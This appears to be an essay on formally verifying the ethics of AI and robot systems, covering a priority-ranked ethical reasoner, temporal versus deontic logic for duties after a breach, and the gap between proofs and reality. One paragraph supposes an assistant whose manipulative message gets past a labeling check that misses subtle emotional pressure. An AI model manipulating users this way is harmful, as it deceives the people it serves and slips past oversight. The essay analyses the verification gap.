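*Formal Raising* proposes extending formal checks to the whole development of a model. Developers would state and rank ethical properties. A formal reasoner would then evaluate actions, and the results would help developers create training examples, order the curriculum and give feedback. The paper implements only the reasoner, a short C program, and demonstrates it on hand-made cases. It outlines the training process but doesn't train a model, so there is no evidence yet that the proposal makes models behave better.

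The program compares two actions by going down the priorities until it reaches a level where one action violates fewer properties, and it prefers that action. In one case, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate protection of life (priority 100), while lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50), so the program prefers the lie. The rule against lying needs no exception, and the output still records the lie as a violation.

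Each property is either violated or not, so the program can't distinguish a small violation from a large one. Suppose one action endangers one person and involves a lie, while another endangers a hundred people and involves no lie. The program treats the two as equal violations of protection of life and avoidance of serious harm, so it compares them on truthfulness and ranks the one that endangers a hundred people higher.

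Some properties are also "hard", meaning the program rejects any action that violates them if another action doesn't. In the example settings, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life isn't, so the program would let a patient die if the only way to save them were discriminatory. The settings are illustrative and a designer can change them, but they show how much depends on a single entry in the table.

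### Can temporal logic express duties after a breach?

Most model checkers use temporal logics, which describe what happens rather than what ought to happen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas warn against representing "obligatory" by an operator for "necessary" or "always". If A is always true, it is true now, so a duty written as □A contradicts its own breach, ¬A. A duty that applies only after a breach would then concern a situation that the logic treats as impossible. Guido Governatori, who studies legal reasoning, has argued that temporal logic can't adequately express duties whose breach can be compensated.

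The data protection norms show what is at stake. Let u be "the company processes data unlawfully" and e "it erases the data". Suppose we try to express compliance as a single formula:

- □¬u ∧ □(u → ◇e) requires the company never to process data unlawfully, and to erase the data if it does.
- □(u → ◇e) requires only that it erase the data after processing them unlawfully.

A company that breaks the law and then erases the data fails the first formula, just like one that never erases them. But it passes the second, as if it had never broken the law. This matters if other norms depend on whether the law was broken. For example, a company might be allowed to share only data that it was permitted to process. If a program treats "permitted" as "compatible with the second formula", the company would count as allowed to share data that it processed unlawfully, as long as it erases them later.

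A defender of temporal logic can reply that the designer should test the two duties separately. Companies that broke the law violate □¬u, but only those that never erased the data violate □(u → ◇e), so the tests distinguish all three. The designer can also add a letter for "a breach has occurred", much like Anderson's V, and use it in norms about fines or sharing data. This is enough if the program only has to judge whether a run complied. If it also has to work out what a set of norms permits, the designer must write axioms for connections that a deontic logic would build in.

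Unfulfilled duties don't automatically persist in a deontic logic either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that an agent that ought to ensure that something eventually happens may no longer have that duty at the next moment, even if it fails to ensure it now and could still do so later. They prove that the duty persists if the agent acts optimally and the event can't happen yet, but an agent that has just broken a norm may well not have acted optimally.

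### A proof about the model

All these guarantees concern a description of the system, and the description can be wrong. Suppose a model checker correctly proves that R2 never gives a patient a drug if the patient's chart lists an allergy to it. Patients need R2 to avoid every drug they are allergic to, including those missing from the chart. If charts list 98% of allergies, the proof doesn't cover the other 2%.

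The same gap affects a robot that acts only when it can prove that it has permission. If R2's sensors wrongly report that a patient is awake, R2 can correctly prove that it has permission to do something harmful. For learned policies, the probabilities in the model may be inaccurate, and a finite model may only approximate the neural network that makes the decisions.

Moral terms widen the gap further. In one example from *Formal Raising*, an assistant must not manipulate its user. If the component that labels the assistant's messages misses subtle emotional pressure, the reasoner will approve a manipulative message. *Formal Raising* compares this to hardware verification, where a proof doesn't cover errors in the model of the chip. A chip designer can at least measure voltages, but people often disagree about what counts as manipulation.

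### What each encoding makes easy to check

Norms that a designer states as separate axioms are the easiest to check against records and individual actions. For example, a prover can derive Forbidden(r2, wait) from the norm about postponing pain relief. If the log shows that R2 waited, R2 has breached a norm, and the derivation shows which one. The designer only needs to add a predicate for what R2 did.

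A logic with a built-in O can express a breach directly, as OA ∧ ¬A. A suitable logic can also derive further duties, including those that follow a violation. But designers know less about how much computation such checks will need. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that the complexity of deontic logic has been explored less than that of other modal logics. For linear temporal logic alone, Priya and Rao cite a result that testing whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, so it needs memory polynomial in the formula's length but may take exponential time. They add that combining temporal and normative operators can make such problems EXPTIME-hard, which means some cases must take exponential time.

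If the model labels actions as forbidden, a standard model checker can test whether the system ever performs one. Calculating duties from values takes more work, but it can reveal obligations that the designer never wrote down. To decide whether those obligations are right, the designer needs something to compare them with. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Mobileye's driving rules, and a hospital would need a list of the duties it expects R2 to have. So even when the norms are built into values, verifying them requires stating at least some of them explicitly.
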